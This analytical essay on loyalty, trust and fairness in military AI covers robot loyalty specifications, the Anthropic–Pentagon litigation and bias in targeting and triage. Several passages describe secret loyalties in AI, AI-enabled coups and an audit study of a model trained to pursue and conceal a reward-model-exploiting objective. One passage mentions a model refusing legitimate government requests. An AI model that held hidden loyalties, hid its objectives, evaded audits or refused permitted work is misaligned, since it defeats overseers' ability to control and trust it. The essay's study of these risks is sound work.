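On most philosophical accounts, trustworthiness is relative to whoever does the trusting, so it is not obvious whether a drone becomes untrustworthy by refusing an enemy platoon's request for help. *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2022) illustrates this with a military drone that belongs to a blue force. The blue force can trust the drone but the red force cannot, so it seems that anyone who calls the drone trustworthy must say to whom.

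Smart and colleagues reject that conclusion. Their main subject is national identity systems, which must serve people with conflicting interests, and they want to be able to call such a system trustworthy without qualification. They start from the idea that someone who is good at promising keeps their promises and avoids making any they cannot keep. The drone has promised red nothing, so it breaks no promise when it refuses to help. Similarly, nobody calls a soldier untrustworthy for refusing to defect. The other side cannot rely on that soldier but has no reason to feel betrayed.

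They conclude that being trustworthy means minimising errors in the expectations of people who trust you. You can do this either by acting as they expect or by telling them that you won't.

This is a convincing defence of a drone that refuses openly. But suppose the drone pretends to accept the platoon's orders and then sends it false positions for blue's tanks. The law of war allows such misinformation, and blue's commanders would consider the drone loyal. Yet the drone has encouraged an expectation that it intends to disappoint, so on this account it is less trustworthy than one that openly refuses. Conversely, a drone that told its own commander at dawn that it would join the enemy at noon, and then did so, would create no false expectation but would still be disloyal. Trustworthiness in this sense therefore cannot replace a specification of loyalty.

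### Loyalty that hides a crime

More loyalty is not always better. When a US Army mental health team surveyed American soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006, only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. These are stated intentions, and some respondents may have been influenced by fear of reprisals or doubt that anyone would investigate, rather than by loyalty. Still, the British Army's warning about "misplaced loyalty" evidently addresses a common problem.

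Ronald Arkin sees an advantage in robots having no friends in the platoon, and so no misplaced loyalty to fellow soldiers. A robot working alongside soldiers could record what everyone did and report any violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

The advantage depends on who controls the robot's reports. A platoon commander who can edit them can hide misconduct even if the robot has no loyalty to the platoon. Soldiers are also harder to silence in one respect, because each decides whether to report, while a single software setting could silence every robot of the same type in every platoon. If three soldiers witness a killing and each independently has a 55 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all three keep quiet is about 9 percent. In a close platoon the chance would be higher, because the same loyalty affects all three.

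### Three specifications

Engineers could write loyalty into a robot in at least three ways, which differ in whose orders count and what can override them:

- *Loyalty to the commander.* The robot carries out every order from one named person.
- *Loyalty to the chain of command.* The robot carries out an order if the person who gives it has the authority to do so and nobody more senior has forbidden it.
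- *Loyalty to the law.* The robot applies the chain-of-command rule but refuses any order to do something unlawful. It also does what the law requires, even if someone orders it not to.

Let c be the person who gives an order, o the order and C the robot's commander. The conditions for carrying out an order are then

Commander: c = C

Chain of command: authorised(c, o) ∧ ¬forbidden(o)

Law: authorised(c, o) ∧ ¬forbidden(o) ∧ ¬unlawful(o)

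The specification of loyalty to the law has to keep the conditions about authority, because a robot loyal only to the law would have no reason to prefer its own army to the enemy's.

Suppose a captain commands a ground robot that surveys a compound after an air strike. Its cameras record two dead fighters and four dead civilians. The robot has to send a damage report to brigade headquarters, and the captain orders it to leave out the civilians.

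Under the commander specification, the robot obeys. It hides nothing from the captain, who already knows about the deaths, so it could even pass an honesty test that required it to be truthful only to the captain. The same loyalty would lead it to delete the video if the captain asked, and to mislead an investigator.

Under the chain-of-command specification, what the robot reports depends on the brigade's orders. If a standing order requires every damage report to list civilian casualties, the captain cannot cancel it, and the robot reports all four deaths. Without such an order, the robot leaves them out. If the brigade commander also wants to hide the deaths, the robot will help hide them from the division above, unless the division has its own reporting order. Moving authority upwards reduces the number of people who can order a cover-up, but each of them can hide more.

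Under the law specification, which looks stricter, the robot must first work out whether the omission is unlawful. American military law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false official statement with intent to deceive. "No civilians killed" would clearly be false, but "Two fighters killed" is true, and whether leaving out the rest makes the report false depends on what the form requires and what its readers will assume. The law of war requires commanders to report breaches, but four civilian deaths are not a breach if the attack was lawful and the expected harm proportionate. The robot might therefore find no clear legal ground for refusing unless a regulation requires it to count civilian casualties, which is much the same rule that the chain-of-command robot needed.

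The captain might also have a good reason for the order. If the enemy can listen to the radio channel, the captain may want to send a short message first and the full report later over a secure link. A robot that treated every omission as a crime would give the enemy information. To tell this case from a cover-up, the robot would have to know who was listening and whether a full report would follow.

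Even a robot that correctly refuses needs instructions about what to do next. The captain could switch it off and write the report without it. A simpler design would have the robot copy its observations to a log that the captain and an inspector outside the unit can both read, but that the captain cannot change. The captain could still write a false report, but the evidence against it would survive, and the robot would not have to judge the captain's motives. This solution is possible because keeping a record does little harm. A log would not be enough if the captain ordered the robot to shoot a prisoner, because even a perfect record would not prevent the killing.

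### The case for law-following machines

Seizing a government usually requires the cooperation of many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If robots replaced the soldiers and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade an army to help.

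Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis with a rival power, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the pressure to deploy them quickly is intense. The engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but the specification doesn't make clear which has priority when the two conflict. Because of this flaw, the robots in some situations carry out illegal orders from the head of state, including orders that could help a coup.

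Their first remedy is for AI systems to follow the law. Developers would write this into their descriptions of how a model should behave and into their contracts with governments, and would make models refuse to help insert secret loyalties into other models. A second remedy is to distribute control, so that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Signatures could enforce part of this if, for example, robots refused to enter the capital in large numbers unless officials from two separate institutions had signed the order. The robots would only have to count signatures, which is much easier than interpreting a constitution.

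The third remedy is to buy military AI from several suppliers. As an invented example, suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of delivering robots with a secret loyalty. If an army buys from one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that its whole force is compromised. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the robots, the chance that at least half the force is compromised falls to 1.4 percent, but the chance that some of it is compromised rises to 19 percent.

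That trade is worthwhile only if the loyal robots could stop the others. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a quarter of the robots might be enough for a coup. The calculation also depends on the suppliers' faults being independent. If all four build on the same language model, the army may in effect have only one supplier.

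The danger Davidson and colleagues describe requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and that has largely taken over the work of soldiers. Armies today still consist mostly of people. They want the safeguards in place before that changes, partly because leaders may find it easier to agree on limits while nobody knows who would benefit from not having them. They admit that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power.

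### Objections to law-following machines

Law is often unclear, and an instruction can be lawful and still dangerous. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI system that replaces senior engineers follows any legal instruction, even unethical ones, including some that prepare the way for a coup. In another, a president deploys AI systems throughout the government with only minimal checks for legality, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. A robot that followed the law as those courts interpreted it would not resist.

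Armies generally expect soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but to obey orders whose legality is merely doubtful. Engineers could give robots the same threshold. The robots would then refuse an order to fire on a parliament, but they would probably obey an order to leave four civilian deaths out of a report that was not required to cover civilians.

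Another objection is that machines judging their commanders' orders would often be wrong. Suppose 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a robot recognises 90 percent of unlawful orders but mistakes 1 percent of lawful ones for unlawful. Out of 100,000 orders, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 999. About 92 percent of its refusals are mistakes, even though it judges most orders correctly. Some of those mistakes could get people killed, for example if the robot refuses to cover a retreating patrol.

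The robot could ask a second officer instead of refusing, which would turn most of the 999 mistakes into delays. But armies also object to delay. The Department of War tells its officials that "speed wins" in military AI and treats the time needed to complete an operation as decisive. For a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, even a few seconds of consultation could be too long. A damage report can usually wait ten minutes, and so can an order to fire on a crowd of demonstrators. The army could therefore require a legal check only for actions where a wrongful order would do great harm and a short delay would do little. The army would have to choose those actions in advance, which again leaves some judgement about law and risk to the people who write the specification.

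### Who sets the limits

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court after failing to agree on what limits a military AI system should have and who should set them. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

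Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but current models were not reliable enough to control them and could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops do. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which implies that lawfulness is too weak a limit. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

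The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over how the armed forces use what they buy. Its January strategy requires models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. An elected government, unlike a company's executives, answers to voters and courts for its wars. The Pentagon also had a practical concern, since commanders who plan an operation around a system need to know that it will work.

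In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

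On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's actions mattered, not its reasons for them.

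The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she distinguished such threats from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive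 in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts emphasised different ways of limiting an AI model. Lin described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude, which had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. Lin discussed one such incident, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority reasoned that if Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contract through training, a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

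A contractual limit binds the army, whose officers can break it in an emergency and answer for it later. An officer in the field may have no way to override a limit trained into the model. A trained limit is therefore better protection against an officer who wants to break the law, but more dangerous if it is badly drawn or the officer didn't know about it. On Smart and colleagues' account, a supplier that announces what its model will refuse to do remains trustworthy, because nobody has a false expectation. The majority feared that Anthropic might alter the model to block work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

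Forethought recommends that AI companies put rules against coups in their contracts with governments, because a leader cannot unilaterally remove terms that are technically enforced. But it also considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties. So a general who worries about the president's robots has reason to want a company to set limits on them, while the president has reason to worry about the company. A legislature could set the limits publicly and bind both the president and the company, although someone would still have to check that the machines complied.

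### Looking for a secret loyalty

Engineers can check much of a robot's resistance to capture with ordinary tools. For example, a model checker can show that the control program never acts on an order without a valid signature. A secret loyalty is harder to rule out because it may affect a model's behavior only in conditions that no tester has thought to create.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover something of this kind. One group of researchers trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken. Reward models are the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, the trained model put chocolate in recipes where chocolate did not belong. The researchers also trained it not to disclose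 this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the first group had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. They searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour and used tools that identify concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover the objective.

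This is encouraging evidence that audits can work, but it comes from one model and four teams. The teams also knew they were looking for something wrong, and the model's objective showed in many ordinary conversations. A loyalty that affected only rare decisions would give auditors fewer clues. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question models from outside detected very little.

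An army that buys a language model should therefore ask for access to the model's internals and training data as well as a chance to talk to it. Forethought also recommends inspecting the code that trained the model. Suppliers may resist, since these are their most valuable secrets. Time is another obstacle, because the Pentagon's January strategy calls for using the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

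Auditors can look for some loyalties by changing who benefits from a decision. They could give a procurement model the same bids twice, swapping the companies' names the second time. If the model chose the same company both times, it would be responding to the name. This test only works if the auditors guess who the beneficiary might be. The army would also need to repeat it after every update to the model.

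### Loyalty that a leader has to earn

A leader has to earn human loyalty and can lose it. A captain who asks a sergeant to hide four deaths risks losing the sergeant's respect, and perhaps the respect of everyone the sergeant tells. That risk discourages some captains from asking. A robot that is loyal to its commander removes the risk, because it will be just as loyal after the request. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about heads of state, who have to keep their soldiers' allegiance but could design robots whose allegiance is permanent.

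Loyalty between people is also mutual. The British Army expects leaders to represent their subordinates' interests, and soldiers may risk their lives to bring back a wounded comrade partly because they would expect the comrade to do the same for them. An army can abandon a damaged robot without wronging it, at least if the sceptics are right that nothing matters to a machine. A functionalist could specify everything the robot does for the unit, but the specification would not give the unit any obligation to the robot.

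Soldiers also have several loyalties that can conflict, from the constitution down to the comrade beside them. An engineer can rank these loyalties for a robot, which then reports a crime without difficulty. A sergeant who reports a friend may lose the friendship and still be right to do it. The sergeant may even report a captain for the captain's own sake, to stop a cover-up before it becomes a worse crime than the original mistake. A robot that follows the law would send the same report about any captain, without being attached to the one it reports.

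## Fairness: whose errors, whose risks and whose rules

A robot that judges every captain by the same standard is fair in one sense of the word. In war the word has at least four senses, and a machine can satisfy one of them while failing another:

- *Equal error rates.* A program that looks for threats mistakes harmless people for attackers equally often in every group of civilians. No rule of the law of war mentions such rates.
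- *The same rules for both sides.* What counts as a surrender or a crime does not depend on whose soldiers are involved. The law requires this, because it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.
- *Impartial medical care.* Medics treat the wounded in order of medical need, whatever their unit or nationality. The law requires this too. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another.
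- *A fair fight.* Each side runs some risk when it tries to kill the other. The law does not require this, and an army may shell soldiers who have no gun that can reach it.

### Three numbers at a checkpoint

Suppose an army installs cameras at a checkpoint, and a program flags people it classifies as attackers. Its *detection rate* is the share of attackers it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless people it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged people who are attackers.

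In this invented example, 10,000 people from a valley and 10,000 from the hills pass through. The valley group includes 1,000 attackers and the hill group 100. In both groups, the program detects 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Valley | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless people | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Attackers flagged | 900 | 90 |
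| Harmless people flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

A harmless person has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged, whichever group they come from, so by that measure the program is fair. But two in three flagged people from the valley are attackers, compared with fewer than one in six from the hills. People from the hills could reasonably complain that 85 percent of the people from their group whom the soldiers stop are innocent.

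Better programming cannot remove this conflict unless it also removes the false alarms. Let p be the share of attackers in a group (its base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Among flagged people, the number of attackers for each harmless person is

p/(1 − p) × d/f

For the valley this is 1/9 × 18 = 2, and for the hills it is 1/99 × 18, or about 0.18. If d and f are the same for both groups, the second factor is too, so different base rates must produce different precision. The exceptions are a program that never flags a harmless person, which has 100 percent precision for both groups, and one that never flags an attacker.

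A commander who wants equal precision could set a stricter threshold for people from the hills. Suppose the program then catches 50 of the 100 hill attackers and flags 25 harmless people from the hills. Its precision is 67 percent for both groups. But it misses half of the hill attackers instead of a tenth, and a harmless person from the valley is 20 times as likely to be flagged as one from the hills. The program also has to know which group each person belongs to, so the army is openly treating the groups differently.

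Which kind of equality matters more depends on what happens to flagged people. If soldiers only search their bags, equal false-alarm rates matter more, because they spread a small burden evenly among the innocent. If soldiers detain them, precision matters more, because each detention needs good grounds. If a gun fires at them, neither kind of equality is enough. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a precision of 67 percent leaves a great deal of doubt because about a third of flagged people are flagged wrongly.

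The example also assumes that somebody knows who the attackers are. In practice, soldiers learn this mainly from the people they stop. If they stop more people from the valley, they will find more attackers there, and the valley's recorded base rate will rise even if the two groups are identical.

### Bias in targeting systems

Armed forces do not appear to have published error rates of this kind for the targeting systems they use. The most detailed study of the problem is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It draws on existing literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It is therefore good evidence of how bias could arise, but not of how common it is.

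SIPRI defines bias in military AI as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair". One way this bias can cause harm is through false alarms. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a program that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter, although many migrant workers use them. Another program might classify any group of armed men as a target, including men out hunting.

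The other kind of harm comes from overlooking civilians. A program that an army uses to estimate how many people are near a target may miss wheelchair users if its training images included few of them. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to 30 percent during a conflict. Suppose, with invented rates, that a program detects 95 percent of people without disabilities and half of those with them. In a village of 100, the same program would miss about 12 people before the war and more than 18 during it.

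Surrender is a difficult case for the same reason. The workshop considered a drone that would spare anyone who raised both arms. Several participants objected that people in different cultures surrender in different ways. Surrenders are also rare, so engineers have few examples with which to train a machine to recognize the other ways.

The law deals with such failures mainly through the duty to take all feasible precautions, which includes checking targets. SIPRI argues that an army may breach this duty through negligence alone, for instance by leaving part of the population out of its data. This duty differs from a duty of equality, because an engineer could equalise the detection rates in the village by making the program miss half the people in every group, which would be much more dangerous.

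The prohibition of adverse distinction, the rule closest to a ban on bias, forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. It clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers targeting. According to SIPRI, a distinction is unlawful if it treats people worse than others in a similar position because of a characteristic such as race, without an objective and reasonable justification. People stopped by soldiers at a checkpoint are arguably in the army's power. If the valley and hill people belonged to different ethnic groups, the stricter threshold for the hills would be lawful only if the difference in base rates justified it.

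The more representative data that SIPRI proposes would reduce errors, but collecting it means watching the local population more closely. Most of the experts wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. This avoids the problem of fairness between groups of civilians by keeping the weapons away from civilians.

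The Pentagon adopted "equitable" as a principle for AI in February 2020, promising to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The principle doesn't specify whether error rates or precision should be equal, so testers cannot use it as a specification. In its January 2026 strategy, the department declared that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in the department and rejected models with ideological "tuning". The principle remains in the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but it is unclear whether it will survive the revision the White House ordered. An official who wants to test a weapon for ethnic bias may now find it easier to cite the legal duty of precaution than the principle.

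### The same rules for friend and enemy

A weapon must distinguish friends from enemies when it chooses a target. It should not distinguish them when it decides who has surrendered, who is a medic or what counts as a crime. Testers could check this by showing a program the same scene twice, with the uniforms swapped the second time. If x is a scene and s(x) is the same scene with the sides exchanged, the requirement is

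breach(x) = breach(s(x))

where breach(x) is true if the program reports a breach of the law of war.

This requirement would suit a robot that records what soldiers do. An army's archive probably contains more footage labelled as the enemy's crimes than as its own, so a neural network trained on it might learn to treat the enemy's uniform as a sign of guilt. The swap test could expose this. But a program that never reported a breach would also pass, so testers would need to check its accuracy. They would also have to swap more than uniforms, since a network could learn to recognise a side by its vehicles or language.

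The swap test does not suit rules of engagement, which bind only one side and may be stricter than the law.

### Whom to treat first

DARPA's In the Moment programme came closest to testing whether engineers can make a military AI impartial. DARPA (2022) planned for it to run for three and a half years in two phases. Researchers would measure how people make difficult decisions, score how closely software matched a given person, and test whether the match predicted trust. Another team would provide legal and ethical advice.

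The first phase concerned triage, or deciding which of several wounded people to treat first. Experienced medics often disagree about this, so the researchers tried to make an AI system decide as a particular medic would, instead of training it to give one correct answer.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) described 62 dilemmas that cognitive scientists had written to test six attributes: fairness, moral desert, utilitarianism (saving as many people as possible), risk aversion, sticking to protocol and continuing to treat one's current patients. They defined fairness as treating people the same regardless of their group, identity or past actions. They defined moral desert as favouring patients with more moral merit, and connected it with justice.

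These two definitions conflict, although many people would call either of them fair. In an example from *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. One language model chose to treat the thief first, but when the researchers steered it towards moral desert, it chose the other patient because of that person's "moral merit". The Geneva Convention's rule would require a medic choosing between two wounded soldiers to go by the severity of their injuries.

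Hu and colleagues steered models towards fairness as follows:

1. They gave the model instructions that defined fairness and described a highly fair decision-maker, then collected five answers to the dilemma.
2. They collected five more answers under instructions that described an unfair decision-maker.
3. Each answer given under the fair instructions added a vote to the option chosen, and each answer given under the unfair instructions subtracted one.
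4. The option with the highest total became the model's decision.

Suppose the fair instructions produce four votes for treating a stranger first and one for treating a friend first, while the unfair instructions produce two for the stranger and three for the friend. The stranger scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the friend scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the model treats the stranger first.

Across all six attributes, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched the "high" targets 49 percent of the time without steering, 80 percent with instructions alone and 83 percent with voting. It matched the "low" targets 86 percent of the time. The method can therefore make a model unfair about as easily as it can make it fair. If a model is impartial only when its instructions tell it to be, its impartiality depends on whoever writes them.

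The results for fairness alone are much less certain, because only six of the 62 dilemmas tested it. The paper ranks fairness as the hardest attribute to steer in one place, but names utilitarianism and risk aversion in another. Ravichandran and colleagues later found that four steered language models chose the right option for fairness in 58 to 83 percent of cases, or 7 to 10 of 12 answers (six dilemmas with two targets each). Two versions of Kaleido, a model built to represent many human values, did best overall but scored only 50 percent on fairness, the score a model would get by giving the same answer whatever the target.

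The wording of the instructions matters too. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which uses similar triage questions, tells the model to "consider fairness as impartiality". Its description of low fairness refers only to priorities that reflect the special demands of military medicine. Someone could read this as a description of ordinary triage.

By the time the programme's evaluation team reported on military medics, it was measuring a different set of attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four:

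- *Merit focus* is how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone favours patients connected with their own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

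None of these attributes is called fairness, though an impartial medic would score low on affiliation focus. The aim had also become to match a medic's score, whatever it was. If a medic favours patients from their own unit, a well-matched AI system will do the same. This could conflict with the Geneva Convention, because belonging to the medic's unit is not a medical reason to favour a patient. To use such a system lawfully, an army would have to fix some attributes for everyone and let the system copy individual medics only on the others, such as whether to search or stay.

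McVay and colleagues found that 64 military medical staff trusted a decision-maker more if its choices matched their own, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched system and an unsteered one, they chose the matched system 85 percent of the time. This is not strong evidence of trust, because a person forced to choose may prefer one of two systems without trusting either.

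One contractor's earlier results were weaker. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant link between matching and trust in a study of 32 medical professionals. In the next study, matching predicted trust when it concerned saving the most lives, but not when it concerned patients' later quality of life. With a new scoring method, matching predicted trust in both cases. The researchers developed that method after seeing the disappointing result, so the test should be repeated with new participants.

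British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, reports that participants did not know until afterwards that they were judging an AI system. It gives no results.

The second phase, which began in April 2025, moved from triage to cybersecurity. Kitware, which builds the models, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that this phase aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation". Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) adds that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 percent. That target measures how willing people are to delegate. In triage, those people would be the medics, and a wounded prisoner would have no say in whether the system should share a medic's preference for the medic's own unit.

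### Dividing things evenly

A scheduler, a program that shares out a resource such as a computer's time among waiting tasks, can divide it evenly without any model of what a medic thinks. Joseph Sifakis, who thinks some properties of a machine depend on what it knows, objects that such a scheduler is not fair in the moral sense. It has no representation of anyone's claim to a share, and it would divide blankets or bombs the same way.

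One reply is that the people affected care about outcomes. A scheduler that alternated the risk from the ten convoy attacks between the two villages would have exposed each village five times. The northern villagers would have been better off, and whether the program understood why would have made little difference to them.

This is a strong reply as long as an even division is the right one. Suppose a scheduler sends a rescue drone, which can carry one patient, alternately to two aid stations. One has twelve patients and the other has three, all equally badly wounded. After six flights, the smaller station is empty and nine people are still waiting at the larger one. The stations received equal numbers of flights, but every patient at the smaller one was evacuated, while a patient at the larger one had only a 1 in 4 chance. Engineers can correct this by dividing flights by patient rather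 than by station and, when wounds differ, by severity as well. Each correction requires somebody to notice that the old division was unfair, which the scheduler cannot do. Sifakis's objection therefore matters less to the people affected on an ordinary day than to whoever has to decide how the program should divide the flights.

### Must a fight be fair?

Complaints about killing from a safe distance are much older than drones. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers", as Rebera and Wood (2025) recall in *Virtues and Rules in War*. They also describe a modern version of the complaint, which the legal scholar Paul Kahn called the paradox of riskless warfare:

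1. Soldiers may try to kill each other because each is defending against a threat from the other.
2. A side that faces no risk is not defending itself.
3. Therefore a side that faces no risk loses its justification for killing.

It is a paradox because every army tries to reduce the risk to its own soldiers, and in doing so undermines its own justification. The move from premise 2 to the conclusion is the weak point, because someone who is perfectly safe may still be defending other people, such as the inhabitants of a town under attack.

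In *War without virtue?*, Robert Sparrow (2013) considers how safety affects the character of pilots who fly armed drones from thousands of kilometres away. They don't need courage and have no chance to develop it. Sparrow argues that loyalty involves a willingness to bear risks for others, and that honour helps soldiers to respect the law when they are tempted to break it. Sparrow thinks remote pilots may have less opportunity to practise these virtues too, but admits that it is hard to justify the feeling that something is wrong with such killing. Artillery crews and bomber pilots also kill people they never see, though they run at least some risk themselves.

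Rebera and Wood reply that courage includes facing disgrace and moral injury as well as death, and that soldiers have always been loyal to distant things such as a regiment or a constitution. As for honour, soldiers may lawfully shoot fleeing enemies who cannot shoot back at that moment, because those enemies may regroup and attack again. Many drone pilots are also in danger themselves, as in Ukraine, where they often work close enough to the front for the enemy to kill them.

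Sparrow also doubts that people who see their targets only on a screen can feel enough compassion to show mercy. Rebera and Wood answer with the case of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript whom Ukrainian drones hunted through a trench in 2023. Anitin came out with raised hands and pleaded to be spared. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a brief discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. A drone then guided him to the Ukrainian lines. One pilot said afterwards that he had felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy. This shows that people can sometimes feel compassion for someone they see only on a screen. The case is less clearly one of mercy, because mercy means sparing someone you are entitled to kill, and the law already forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered.

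The case depends on people who could see Anitin and had time to talk. A drone that selects its own target without a radio link can spare only those whose surrender its software recognises, and it would not take a second look out of pity. Its makers might train it to recognise raised hands, which would be enough for Anitin but not for someone who surrendered in another way.

The debate suggests a more practical requirement than giving the enemy a sporting chance, which the law does not ask for and nobody is likely to build into a robot. Rebera and Wood agree with the political scientist Marcus Schulzke that soldiers who are out of danger can be held to a higher standard, because they have more time to think and less to fear. A frightened sentry who fires at a shape in the dark may have an excuse, but an army that replaces the sentry with a robot loses that excuse, because delay then endangers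 only a machine. Engineers could therefore program the robot not to fire on an unidentified person merely to protect itself, and testers could check this by sending dummies towards it at night. The army would have to accept losing some robots to reduce the risk to civilians.

### What a fair person adds

Suppose the checkpoint program flags the same farmer four times in a week because he carries a rifle and a prepaid phone. He tells the sergeant that he hunts and that everyone in his village uses such phones. A fair sergeant listens, checks his story and tells the next shift. She may also conclude that the program is wrong about the whole village and ask her captain to change the settings.

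Engineers could build part of this into the system. It could record complaints, tell the farmer which features caused the flag and alert an officer when one village produces many false alarms. But someone must first decide that villages are the groups to compare. The sergeant can learn from the farmer that the army has been comparing the wrong groups, or that an equal chance of being searched is a greater burden on a man who loses a day's work each time.

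She can also imagine standing in the queue herself. People often discover this way that a rule they apply evenly is bad, which gives them a reason to change it even if nobody has complained. If she apologises to the farmer, she acknowledges that the army owed him better treatment, whereas an apology printed by the checkpoint would show only that someone had programmed it to print one.

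## What soldiers infer when a machine seems loyal or honest

A farmer may find a checkpoint's printed apology soothing even though he knows that somebody programmed the checkpoint to print it. Soldiers have similarly mixed responses to machines, and for them a wrong expectation can be fatal. A soldier who calls a robot loyal may at first mean only that it has never broken down, but may later expect it to stay with the squad under fire, even though nobody has tested whether it will.

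### Robots with names

For *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the remote-controlled robots they used to inspect and take apart explosives. Carpenter found them through social media, fliers and other participants. Each filled in a questionnaire, then gave an interview that covered prepared topics but left room for their own stories.

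All 23 interviewees described a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system. Many also named their robots, called them "he" or "she" and treated them a little like pets or mascots. One sailor said a robot had "given its life", then called it just a machine, and ended with "Poor little fella." The interviewees usually did this knowingly and with some humour.

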